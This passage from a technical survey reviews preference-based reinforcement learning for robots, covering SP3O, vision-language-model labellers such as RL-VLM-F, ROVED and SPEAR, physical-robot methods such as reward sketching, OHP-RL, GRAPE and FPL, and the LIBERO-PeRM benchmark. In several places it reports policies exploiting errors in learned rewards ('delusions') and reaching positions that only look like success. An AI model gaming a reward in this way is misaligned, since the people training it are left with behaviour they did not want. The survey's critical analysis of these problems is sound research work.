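CPL and PAWS both learn from a fixed set of clips. If the resulting policy does something that no clip shows, nobody compares that behavior with a better one. Hejna and colleagues leave to future work a version of CPL that collects human preferences during training.

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) present a method in which the robot does practise, without a reward model or a critic. They agree that people care where a clip leads but doubt that labellers know the best policy. They therefore assume that a person judges a clip by adding the reward in it to an estimate of the reward the robot will receive afterwards if it keeps acting as it does now. Someone who sees an arm moving toward a drawer can make that estimate without knowing the best way to open the drawer.

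In each round, the robot makes several runs with its current policy, and the program cuts them into clips and asks several labellers about each pair. If a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first clip, the inverse of the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in value as

$$D = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$D$ is 1.05 if 37 of 50 labellers choose the first clip, and −1.05 if only 13 do. SP3O makes the actions in the first clip more likely when $D$ is positive and less likely when it is negative, in proportion to the size of $D$. It makes several updates from one set of answers, adjusting for how much the policy has changed since the robot recorded the clips. Like PPO, it limits the effect of each change.

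Assmus and colleagues also derive a trade-off in the length of the clips. The error in estimating a policy's value is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here $L$ is the clip length, $N$ the total number of steps the labellers watch, $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails, and $\nu$ the largest error in a person's estimate of the future. For a fixed $N$, longer clips give fewer comparisons but depend less on that estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, lengthening clips from 5 to 50 steps more than triples the first term and reduces the second by about a third. In tests on HalfCheetah, the best clip length grew with the amount of footage, as the bound implies.

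The main tests used three simulated robots, Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, and compared SP3O with three other methods that have no reward model and rely on judgements of whole runs. For the longest runs, SP3O with at least one of its three clip lengths beat all three methods on every robot, averaged over 100 repetitions. Assmus and colleagues did not compare it with PEBBLE or any other method that learns a reward. Their simulated labeller had an advantage over people, because it estimated the robot's future from the rest of the recorded run, which a person watching a clip doesn't see.

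The number of answers is far beyond what people could provide. With runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, each of the 100 updates uses about 900 pairs, and the simulated labeller answers each pair 50 times. That makes about 4.5 million answers, compared with 50,000 in PEBBLE's largest budget, and they would take people 3,750 to 6,250 hours at the speed of the 2017 contractors.

A reward model greatly reduces the number of answers people have to give, because it can score new experience. With PEBBLE, the robot practises for thousands of steps between feedback sessions, and the model scores every step although nobody has watched it. SP3O, which has no reward model, needs new answers for each new batch of experience. CPL's policy contains a kind of score, since $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is always the advantage for some reward function. But Hejna and colleagues' proof shows that this score can't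 replace the reward during practice, because if a robot trains on it with the same bonus for randomness, the best policy is the one the robot already has.

In return, CPL has fewer networks to train and fewer settings to tune, and it leaves out the stage in which a policy searches for behaviour that a reward model overrates. The exchange is attractive when the robot already has a large store of reasonable behaviour, as when developers train a large policy by imitation and then tune it on preferences, but poor when the robot starts from nothing and has one person to teach it. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O suits only tasks for which feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest letting written rules or another AI system answer in place of people, or training a network to predict the answers, though they warn that such a network may bring back some of the problems of a reward model.

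## 2024 to 2026: vision-language models as labellers

SP3O needs so many answers that Assmus and colleagues suggested letting another AI system give them. Robotics researchers were already doing this by 2024 with vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. The program gives the model a sentence describing the task and two images of the robot's work, and asks which image is closer to the goal. Unlike a scripted teacher, the model needs no written reward function, so it could in principle label tasks for which nobody can write one.

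### RL-VLM-F puts the model in the teacher's place

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built *RL-VLM-F* on PEBBLE and kept its relabelling and SAC. They chose pairs at random and shortened each clip to a single image. The reward model learned from images, while the policy received numerical readings.

The vision-language model labels each pair of images in two stages. It first describes in prose what each image shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. It is then given this reply and prompted for one number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the reply is inconclusive or there is no difference. Only the description of the goal in the prompts changes between tasks. Prompting for the number straight away lowered success on three of four tasks.

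The program discards every pair that the vision-language model marks −1, meaning "no difference". B-Pref's Equal teacher also declares ties, but B-Pref keeps those pairs and trains the reward model to score the two clips alike. Discarding ties is safer when the vision-language model may have missed a difference, but it wastes the time and money spent on the query.

Wang and colleagues tested seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. They allowed 20,000 queries for each of the three Meta-world tasks and 10,000 to 12,000 for each of the others except cloth folding. Gemini-Pro handled the cloth poorly, so they used GPT-4V for that task, and its usage quota limited them to 500 queries.

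On every task except the cloth task, the robot did at least as well as it did with labels computed from the true reward, and on the cube task it did better. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the written reward includes points for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into a hole.

Asking the vision-language model to score each image from 0 to 1 worked worse than asking it to compare images on all seven tasks. On the drawer task, the vision-language model probably gave mostly zeros, and the reward model learned to predict zero everywhere. However, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings can make better use of a model's feedback than comparisons, so the format alone may not explain the worse results.

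The simulated setup made labelling considerably easier. In the Meta-world tasks, Wang and colleagues started the gripper close to the object, pointed the camera at the object and made the robot transparent. Reproducing that transparency with a physical robot would require editing the arm out of every image.

### How accurate are the answers?

Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with the true reward and sorted the pairs by the difference in progress between the two images. Correct answers outnumbered wrong ones on every task, and the model was generally more accurate and less often undecided when that difference was larger.

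*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives percentages for newer models, using 100 image pairs per task. The table shows five of the paper's ten tasks.

| Model | Rope | Water | Ball | Cube | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 70% | 87% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 81% | 65% | 60% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76% | 70% | 55% | 52% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
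| CLIP | 54% | 48% | 56% | 47% | 7% |

The test counts "no difference" and "the first image is better" as the same answer, which is correct for half the pairs. A model that never picks the second image therefore scores 50%, and Gemma may have been doing this.

Gemini's figures are also slightly inflated because they combine results from different prompts. With the one-stage prompt that Chen and colleagues went on to use in training, Gemini was right on 73% of the ball pairs and only 58% of the water pairs. Asking GPT-4.1-nano to describe the images first raised its accuracy from 50% to 81% on the cube but lowered it from 84% to 60% on the ball. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, likewise find that such models need careful prompting to give good rewards. *VLP*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues, trains a model specifically to compare manipulation behaviour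 instead of using a general-purpose one.

Policies trained on Gemini's labels nevertheless succeeded in every test on the six simpler tasks, including the water task, with both Chen and colleagues' method and their rerun of RL-VLM-F. Chen and colleagues tested only the best version of each policy, in five episodes for each of three runs, so the success rate is generous. The result is still surprising because, in tests by Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE usually failed at Button Press when a simulated teacher got a random 20% of the answers wrong. The difference may be that a vision-language model errs mostly on close pairs, where a mistake does less damage.

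RL-VLM-F is now mainly of historical interest. Newer models have replaced both of its labellers, and even Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from December 2024, so the table probably understates what current models can do. But a better labeller can't remove the limits of scoring single images. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that must keep moving clockwise around a ring. No position on the ring is better than another, so a score for each position can't teach the agent to move. They add a second network that compares the current image with one from 16 steps earlier and rewards progress between them. In four Minecraft tasks, their method succeeded in 52% to 95% of attempts and RL-VLM-F in 29% to 53%.

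### ROVED: a cheap labeller with an expensive one behind it

Large vision-language models are slow. In tests reported in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 1.5 Pro took about 5 seconds per query, no faster than the human contractors in Christiano et al. (2017). The paper's method, ROVED, does most of the labelling with a much smaller kind of model that takes less than 0.009 seconds per query.

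A vision-language embedding model converts an image $o_t$ and a task description $l$ into two lists of numbers, $F_I(o_t)$ and $F_L(l)$, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$r_t = \frac{F_L(l) \cdot F_I(o_t)}{\lVert F_L(l) \rVert \, \lVert F_I(o_t) \rVert}$$

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024) had used this similarity, computed with the embedding model CLIP, directly as a reward in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. This reward is too crude for manipulation. When Ghosh and colleagues trained robots only on rewards from two such models, neither model's rewards led to meaningful success.

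ROVED instead adds up the similarities over a 50-step clip and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. It then applies RIME's filter to these labels. RIME would discard the doubtful labels, but ROVED sends some of those pairs to a more reliable labeller, which the paper calls the oracle. The oracle labels 250 pairs at the start, then at most 32 of every 128 new pairs.

The oracle's answers also train two small networks added on top of the embedding model, whose weights stay fixed. The same networks learn to infer which action the robot took between two consecutive images, which teaches them what the robot's movements look like. Without either kind of training, success rose at first and later fell.

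The table compares the number of oracle queries with the number PEBBLE needed for similar performance. The counts for individual tasks come from the project page for *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*.

| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE | Saving | Time for ROVED's queries at 3 to 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 50 to 83 minutes |
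| Button Press | 1,500 | 4,000 | 63% | 75 to 125 minutes |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% | 4.2 to 6.9 hours |
| Drawer Open, after learning Door Open | 2,500 | 25,000 | 90% | 2.1 to 3.5 hours |

The 80% saving is the largest across eight tasks, and on most of them the saving was 50%. It also depends on PEBBLE needing 25,000 queries to open a drawer. In tests by Liang and colleagues, PEBBLE succeeded 94% of the time on that task with 5,000 queries and 50-step clips, the same as ROVED. The two laboratories' other settings differ, but the 80% saving is not firm, because it would disappear if PEBBLE's result from Liang and colleagues were used for the comparison. The 90% figure covers only the second task and excludes the answers already used for opening the door.

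Ghosh and colleagues write that the oracle may be a person or a large vision-language model, but they describe no human labellers and don't say who answered in the main experiments. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, calls the same answers "human feedback". A scripted teacher is much more likely to have given them, because PEBBLE's five runs on Drawer Open alone used 125,000 answers, which would take a person 104 to 174 hours.

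In a separate test, Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the oracle on a few tasks. ROVED matched or beat RL-VLM-F with 10,000 queries instead of 20,000.

### SPEAR asks what the model can answer

Many queries to a vision-language model produce no label at all, because the model finds no difference between the images. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, train a small network to predict the chance $D$ that the model will give an answer. The program multiplies this chance by the usual measure of how much the reward model would learn:

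$$\text{score} = D \times \text{information gain}$$

A pair with an information gain of 0.5 but only a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.10. A pair with a gain of 0.3 and a 90% chance scores 0.27, so the program queries that pair first. The program also avoids choosing many similar pairs at once.

SPEAR also changes the prompt. With RL-VLM-F's wording, the model tended to favour the second image and sometimes attributed features of one image to the other. Wu and colleagues ask the model to describe each image separately before comparing them, and encourage it to abstain when uncertain.

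Their other addition addresses the start of training, when a robot moving at random gives the labeller little to compare. The vision-language model writes a small program that computes a rough reward from measurable quantities, such as the distance from the gripper to the handle. The robot trains on this reward until it stops improving, then switches to the reward learned from comparisons. After the switch, the program occasionally runs a random policy so that the robot keeps seeing new situations.

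The table shows success rates near the end of training, averaged over five runs. SPEAR and RL-VLM-F both used an open model, InternVL3-78B, and the same query schedule.

| Task | PEBBLE, scripted teacher | Model-written reward only | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10.0% | 34.8% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| Drawer Close | 88.1% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Button Press | 41.2% | 53.7% | 17.9% | 67.0% |
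| Soccer | 91.0% | 8.9% | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Door Close | 73.0% | 99.8% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Window Open | 5.3% | 87.7% | 69.2% | 84.9% |
| Average | 51.4% | 63.4% | 65.1% | 88.9% |

SPEAR outperforms RL-VLM-F by a large margin, most of which comes from Drawer Open and Button Press. The results reported for PEBBLE are questionable. Even with a teacher that makes no errors, PEBBLE opened the window in only 5% of attempts, compared with about half in Park and colleagues' experiments with 400 queries.

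To measure the effect of better queries alone, Wu and colleagues removed the model-written reward and counted the queries needed to reach 30% success on Drawer Open. SPEAR used 960 and RL-VLM-F used 1,640. The model returned no usable answer for 29.6% of SPEAR's queries and 55.5% of RL-VLM-F's, leaving 676 and 729 usable answers. Nearly all the reduction therefore came from getting usable answers to a larger share of queries, and each usable answer was about as informative as one from RL-VLM-F.

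The total time fell from 13.6 hours to 9.1. Machine labelling saved human attention here, but it was much slower than a human. Each query took about 30 seconds, while a person working at the contractors' speed could have answered all 960 in 48 to 80 minutes.

Wu and colleagues also ran the whole method on a physical Mobile ALOHA robot, with a smaller model as the labeller. The robot learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, using 720, 660 and 500 comparisons respectively. They report when each policy converged but not its success rate.

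### Whose preferences are these?

A person who trains a robot from comparisons may have preferences that the task description leaves out. "Open the drawer" doesn't specify how fast, how gently or how far from the cup beside it the arm should move. The vision-language model fills these gaps with its own interpretation, and in RL-VLM-F its labels couldn't reflect the arm's movements because the arm was invisible. The user can write a longer description, but has to think of each preference beforehand, and comparisons were attractive partly because they spare people from doing so.

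Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared the model's choices with people's. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy against the benchmark's written reward, and Wu and colleagues measured it on frames from a demonstration, where the later frame should be closer to the goal. In Cheng and colleagues' study, students contradicted a written reward in nearly 40% of their answers, so a labeller can agree closely with a reward and still disagree with the people it replaces.

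Labellers can also make mistakes that depend on what the camera shows, as they did with the grasping robot of 2017 that misled them. If a labeller errs at random, more labels help because the errors partly cancel. CLIP was wrong on 93 of 100 drawer pairs, so more of its labels would only train the reward model more strongly to favour a shut drawer. ROVED's filter would not necessarily catch this. If the reward model has learned the same mistake and gives the wrong clip a 90% chance of being the better one, the embedding model's wrong label has a loss of only 0.11, so the program accepts it and never sends the pair to the oracle. The oracle's early answers make this less likely if they cover the behaviour in question.

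Wu and colleagues tested how often five models were confidently wrong about pairs of frames from a demonstration. The average results with their cautious prompt are below.

| Frames between the two images | No answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6 to 10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11 to 20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21 to 30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

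They conclude that the feedback is reliable in their setup, with an average accuracy of 92.3%. This is persuasive for clearly different images. But demonstrations show a robot doing the task properly, whereas a policy in training may find positions that only look like success. SPEAR also favours answerable pairs, which steers it away from small visible differences, such as whether a gripper has closed on a handle or stopped just short. When Wu and colleagues compared rules for choosing queries, they used a simulated labeller that errs at random for a given size of difference, so those tests can't show the effect of a consistent misreading.

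Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward and the policy may inherit the model's biases, and advise checking how a policy behaves before using it where safety matters. ROVED offers a more direct remedy because a person could serve as its oracle and correct the embedding model, but nobody has shown that this works when success is measured by that person's own preferences. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* uses language differently. A single reward model learns to score behaviour on each quality that people have named, so the judgements still come from people.

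## 2019 to 2026: preference learning on physical robots

Most of the results so far come from simulators, where a robot can fall over thousands of times without damage. A physical robot can't run faster than real time. At 20 control steps a second, a million steps take about 14 hours, and the 200 million steps that TRPO used to train a simulated hopping robot would take almost four months.

Someone also has to put the objects back after every attempt. If an attempt lasts 200 steps, a million steps contain 5,000 attempts, and spending ten seconds resetting the objects after each one adds another 14 hours. The robot can also damage itself or its surroundings. PEBBLE's exploration phase rewards the robot for reaching any unfamiliar state, including one in which its arm hits the table.

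Some researchers train in simulation and transfer the policy to a robot, as in the few-shot trial on a Franka arm and DAPPER's trial on ANYmal, but then none of the training feedback is about the physical robot. A robot trained on hardware has to learn more from each hour of robot time and each minute of human attention. Comparisons aren't an obvious choice for this because, as Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, they are easy to give but carry little information, so a robot may need more comparisons than it would demonstrations.

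### Reward curves drawn over video

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, collected much more information per video. Annotators at DeepMind moved through a recording of a robot arm and drew a curve, from 0 to 1, showing how close the arm was to finishing its task. They used a green band at the top only for frames in which the task was complete. One person could annotate hundreds of frames a minute.

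Annotators agreed well on which moments of an attempt were better, but they used the scale differently. Cabi and colleagues therefore turned the curves back into comparisons, between frames of the same attempt. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at frame $x_q$ than at frame $x_t$, the reward model should score $x_q$ at least 0.1 higher, and the loss penalises any shortfall:

$$\max\{0,\; \hat r(x_t) - \hat r(x_q) + 0.1\}$$

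If $x_q$ scores 0.50 and $x_t$ scores 0.45, the penalty is 0.05. A second penalty pushes the scores of completed frames above 0.9 and all other frames below 0.7. An attempt of 200 frames contains 19,900 pairs, so a single curve can supply thousands of comparisons, though many are nearly identical.

Cabi and colleagues used a Sawyer arm with a two-fingered gripper, working over a basket 35 cm square. They stored everything the arm did, over 400 hours of data, whether a person, a trained policy or a script making random movements controlled it. For each new task, the reward model scored all the stored data. PEBBLE's later relabelling is similar, but this method also turned attempts at old tasks into training data for a new one. They trained the policy offline and ran the arm only to test policies and record more data.

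With 894 annotated attempts, the arm learned to lift a green block 80% of the time, or 50% with objects it had never seen. With 1,201 annotated attempts, it stacked a green block on a red one 60% of the time, or 40% with unseen objects. Each of these four percentages is based on ten starting positions, so a single attempt changes it by 10 points. With 585 annotated attempts, the arm lifted a cloth in 74% of 50 trials. A person working at 200 to 400 frames a minute would need 10 to 20 hours to draw the curves for stacking.

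The old data was essential, since a policy trained only on attempts at lifting never lifted the block in the tests. Leaving out even the random movements reduced success with unseen objects from 50% to 20%.

Early policies exploited errors in the learned reward, as policies in simulation do. Cabi and colleagues call these errors "delusions". An annotator drew reward curves for some of the attempts that showed them, and the team then retrained the reward model and the policy, typically two or three times per task.

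In a separate experiment, the policy learned while the arm practised inserting a USB key into a computer. The arm could move only within an 8 by 8 by 15 cm space, and a safety controller limited its force. The team started with 100 annotated demonstrations, and the annotator drew about 65 more curves during training. The average success rate over three runs passed 80% within eight hours.

Cabi and colleagues acknowledge that a progress curve is hard to draw for walking, which repeats, or for tasks in which speed matters. The ranking loss also compares moments only within the same attempt, so the model can't learn from it that one successful attempt was gentler than another.

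### Corrections read as preferences

A person watching a robot arm will usually take over before it breaks something. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each such intervention as a preference label, obtained without querying the person. The label marks the person's action $a_p$ as preferred over the action $a_w$ that the policy proposed at that moment.

In their experiments, an operator corrected a Franka arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions. The reward doesn't come from these preferences. An image classifier gives 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and the policy and critic learn from that reward much as in SAC. The preferences add a second loss for the policy's current action $\tilde a$:

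$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p \rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w \rVert\big)$$

This pulls the policy toward the person's action and away from the rejected one. A small network sets the strength of this pull, $\beta(s)$, for each state. Where the person intervened, the network's training target is the logistic function of $Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a)$, so the pull weakens once the critic assigns the robot's own action as high a value as the person's. Elsewhere, training pushes $\beta$ toward zero.

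If the critic scores the person's action at 0.8 and the robot's at 0.3, the target is 0.62. Ignoring the bonus for randomness, an attempt can earn at most 1 point, so the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73. The person's correction therefore keeps some influence even when the critic scores it below the robot's action.

Mo and colleagues tested three tasks: pressing a bell from above without knocking it over, pushing a ball, and moving a sandbag, which changes shape in the gripper. All the baselines also used human interventions. HG-DAgger only imitates them, HIL-SERL treats them as extra experience, and SILRI keeps the policy close to a second policy that imitates them. HACO and PVP pass preferences to the policy through the critic. The table shows the trained policies' success rates without human help.

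| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL is clearly ahead only at pushing the ball. On the sandbag it beat SILRI by 2 points, which would be a single attempt if each rate comes from 50 attempts, as the even percentages suggest. But OHP-RL coped better with crude corrections. When the operator only moved the arm away from danger instead of toward the goal, OHP-RL fell to 52% and SILRI to 30%. This is a practical advantage because preventing an accident takes less skill than demonstrating the right movement.

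When preferences were used without the task reward, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%. Mo and colleagues report that the rate of operator intervention fell during training, but they don't give the number of corrections, so the human effort is hard to compare with a query budget. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also uses preferences from interventions to train a policy and critic, on five tasks with physical robots.

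### GRAPE adjusts a policy that can already do the task

Many recent robots start from a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers train it to imitate demonstrations of many tasks. After this training, it already attempts the task sensibly, so it doesn't need a phase of random movement, and preferences only have to improve its behavior.

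Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, adjust OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, by applying direct preference optimization to whole attempts. They keep a frozen copy of the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as a reference. For a preferred attempt $\zeta_w$ and a rejected attempt $\zeta_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\zeta_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(\zeta_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_l)}\right]\right)$$

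where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi(\zeta)$ is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the attempt. This is the cross-entropy loss of 2017, with the summed reward replaced by $\beta$ times the change in log-probability since the start of training. At first the policy and its copy agree, so the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred attempt by 10 and lowers that of the other by 10, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.13. Contrastive Preference Learning has a similar loss but no reference policy.

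People don't choose between the attempts, because Zhang and colleagues consider this too expensive. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, a vision model finds key points in the images, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage. The costs can reflect different aims, such as avoiding collisions. The program combines them as

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \prod_i e^{-C_i}$$

Zhang and colleagues use a product rather than a sum to reflect how a bad early stage spoils later ones. But the product equals $e^{-\sum_i C_i}$, so on its own it ranks attempts exactly as the total cost does.

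The final score also includes whether the attempt succeeded and its probability under the policy. Including the probability favours what the policy already tends to do, a risk similar to that of SURF's pseudo-labels. The program pairs each of the best $m$ attempts at a task with each of the worst $m$, trains on the resulting $m^2$ pairs, and repeats the process with attempts by the updated policy.

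Zhang and colleagues evaluated the policies on a physical robot in 300 trials over 30 tasks, many of which involved unfamiliar objects, scenes or wording. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of trials, compared with 39.3% for direct preference optimization on single steps and 32.3% for OpenVLA trained only by imitation. On familiar tasks, the rates were 67.5%, 50% and 45%, respectively. GRAPE's preferences came from a program written by another AI model, not from people.

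*FlowPRO* (2026) collects preference pairs for vision-language-action models from an operator who intervenes on the physical robot. The operator first chooses how far to wind the robot back, so the starting points vary. Each intervention yields both a better and a worse attempt.

### Folding clothes one way and not another

Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, studied folding clothes, a task on which people's preferences differ. These preferences are hard to put into words, so people expressed them by steering the robot. For each of three garment types and three ways of folding it, a new policy learned from 60 demonstrations of the preferred way and 60 of an unwanted way. It started from a reference policy that had learned a third way from 100 demonstrations.

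These are diffusion policies, which start with random numbers and remove noise step by step until a sequence of actions remains. The probability of an action is hard to compute for such a policy. The preference losses use the error in predicting the noise instead. If $\epsilon$ is noise added to a demonstrated action, the new policy's gain over the reference is

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2$$

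Training raises the gain for preferred demonstrations and lowers it for unwanted ones. Moletta and colleagues compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with two variants. Relative preference optimization (RPO) compares each preferred demonstration with all the unwanted ones in a batch and gives more weight to those that look similar to it. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses a good or bad label for each demonstration instead of pairs. Their own method, RKO, combines KTO's labels with RPO's weights.

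Two small Lite6 arms folded the garments, with ten runs for each policy on each task. Each run received partial credit for every correct pick and place, up to a total score of 1. The table averages the published scores over the three ways of folding each garment.

| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
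| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

RKO beat imitation on all nine tasks. DPO was no better than imitation on average, although Moletta and colleagues write that preference methods consistently outperformed imitation. RKO's small lead over KTO could be due to chance, since scores varied widely between runs.

The preference methods also had an advantage in the comparison. They started from a policy that could already fold the same garment and trained on 60 extra demonstrations, whereas the imitation policy started from a different folding task and trained only on the 60 preferred demonstrations. These differences may explain some of the gain. The preferences were based on three fixed folding sequences, each used in turn as the preferred, unwanted and reference sequence, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method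 would suit a particular household.

### Several answers for each pair

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* stays closest to asking people for comparisons. Its method, FPL, addresses pairs of attempts that have no clear winner. For example, one attempt at serving toast may use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators compare the two attempts on each quality separately instead of choosing an overall winner. For the toast task, they named the qualities themselves and gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs, using 41 labels, many of them synonyms.

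The reward model, a fine-tuned vision-language model, scores a whole attempt on each quality. The policy then learns to imitate all the stored attempts, with their scores written into the instruction. An attempt at folding shorts might carry the label "Fast: 1.2", meaning 1.2 standard deviations faster than average. After training, the user asks for high scores. As with Contrastive Preference Learning, this method limits reward exploitation, but somebody has to choose scores that the robot can reach.

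Stanford researchers developed FPL and tested it on a Franka arm, with about 20 trials per method and task. In the table, the policy trained on one overall preference per pair used 800 to 1,625 comparisons per task, so its annotators watched three to six times as many pairs as FPL's.

| Task | Pairs for FPL | Imitation | One overall preference | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 68% | 77% | 94% |
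| Plating toast | 295 | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube into a chosen bowl | 250 | 33% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | | 31% | 34% | 75% |

The best baseline, which imitated the demonstrations and any successful later attempts, averaged 37%. The bowl task inevitably favoured FPL because the other policies could not be given the choice of bowl. Without that task, FPL still leads this baseline by 33 points.

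Judging each quality took a little over half as long as making an overall choice, because annotators could judge several qualities from one viewing. Comparing a pair on five qualities would take about 2.7 times as long as making one overall choice. Three of the paper's authors worked on collecting the data and preferences, and the paper describes no independent annotators, so it is unclear how well FPL works with untrained users.

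### What remains of the 2017 recipe

GRAPE and FPL still use the Bradley-Terry formula and cross-entropy loss to model choices between pairs. The 2017 method learned the task from preferences alone, but these newer methods learn it from demonstrations and use preferences to refine the policy. People or programs judge whole attempts instead of clips lasting a second or two. GRAPE and RKO have no reward model, and FPL has one but doesn't train the policy to maximise it. OHP-RL still learns by trial and error, with a reward from a success classifier.

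These changes reduce the robot's practice from millions of steps to a few hundred attempts. For folding shorts, FPL used 138 demonstrations and 130 further attempts. But because these methods start by imitating people, they can't easily learn a behavior that nobody has demonstrated, whereas Hopper learned its backflip in 2017 without a demonstration.

### Does the robot do it the user's way?

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark that measures both task success and whether the robot followed a user's preference, which a success rate alone doesn't show. Its 312 tasks build on an existing set of manipulation tasks and add preferences such as keeping away from an object, picking up a mug by its handle or choosing a coaster to protect the table. Each attempt gets a satisfaction mark of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, which counts only if the task succeeds.

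Without further training, $\pi_{0.5}$, the strongest of six models, completed 97.5% of tasks with a preference about movement but averaged 24.4% for satisfying the preference. With preferences about skills, it completed 100% of tasks and averaged 25% for satisfaction. A policy would get the same averages if every success earned a mark of ¼, so 25% probably means that the robot ignored the preference.

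Fine-tuning on demonstrations raised satisfaction to 82%, but satisfaction fell to 28% when the objects were arranged in a new way. It was 43% when the instruction merely implied the preference, for example by saying that guests would use the items immediately instead of asking the robot to hurry. Adding ordinary demonstrations to the training data raised the 43% figure to 70% but lowered satisfaction of preferences about movement.

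In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a model learns from labelled demonstrations to recognise how somebody did a task, then labels demonstrations of a new task. The paper reports that preference following on a physical robot rose from 52.5% to 92.5%, with similar task success.

In both cases the robot receives the preference in words. LIBERO-PeRM contains only preferences that its designers could state and measure automatically. Fifteen people rated the plausibility of these preferences at 8.35 out of 10 on average, but nobody trained a robot to suit themselves. Bıyık describes work that comes closer to this, in which users of a powered leg exoskeleton compared and rated its gaits. Only the wearer can tell whether a gait is comfortable, so a written reward or scripted teacher could not have provided this feedback.

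The main hardware trials differ widely in what counts as a label and who supplied it.

| Work | Robot | Labels | Labellers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabi and colleagues, blocks and cloth | Sawyer arm | 585 to 1,201 reward curves per task | Human annotators | Offline, in rounds |
| Cabi and colleagues, USB key | Sawyer arm | 100 annotated demonstrations, about 65 more curves | Human annotator | Online |
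| Zhang and colleagues | Robot running OpenVLA | Automatic rankings of attempts | Model-written costs, success and the policy's own score | Offline, in rounds |
| Mo and colleagues | Franka arm | Interventions, total not given | Human operator | Online |
| Moletta and colleagues | Two Lite6 arms | 60 preferred and 60 unwanted demonstrations per way of folding | People steering the arms | Offline |
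| *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | Franka arm | 239 to 325 pairs per task, several answers each | Human annotators, possibly the authors | Offline, in rounds |
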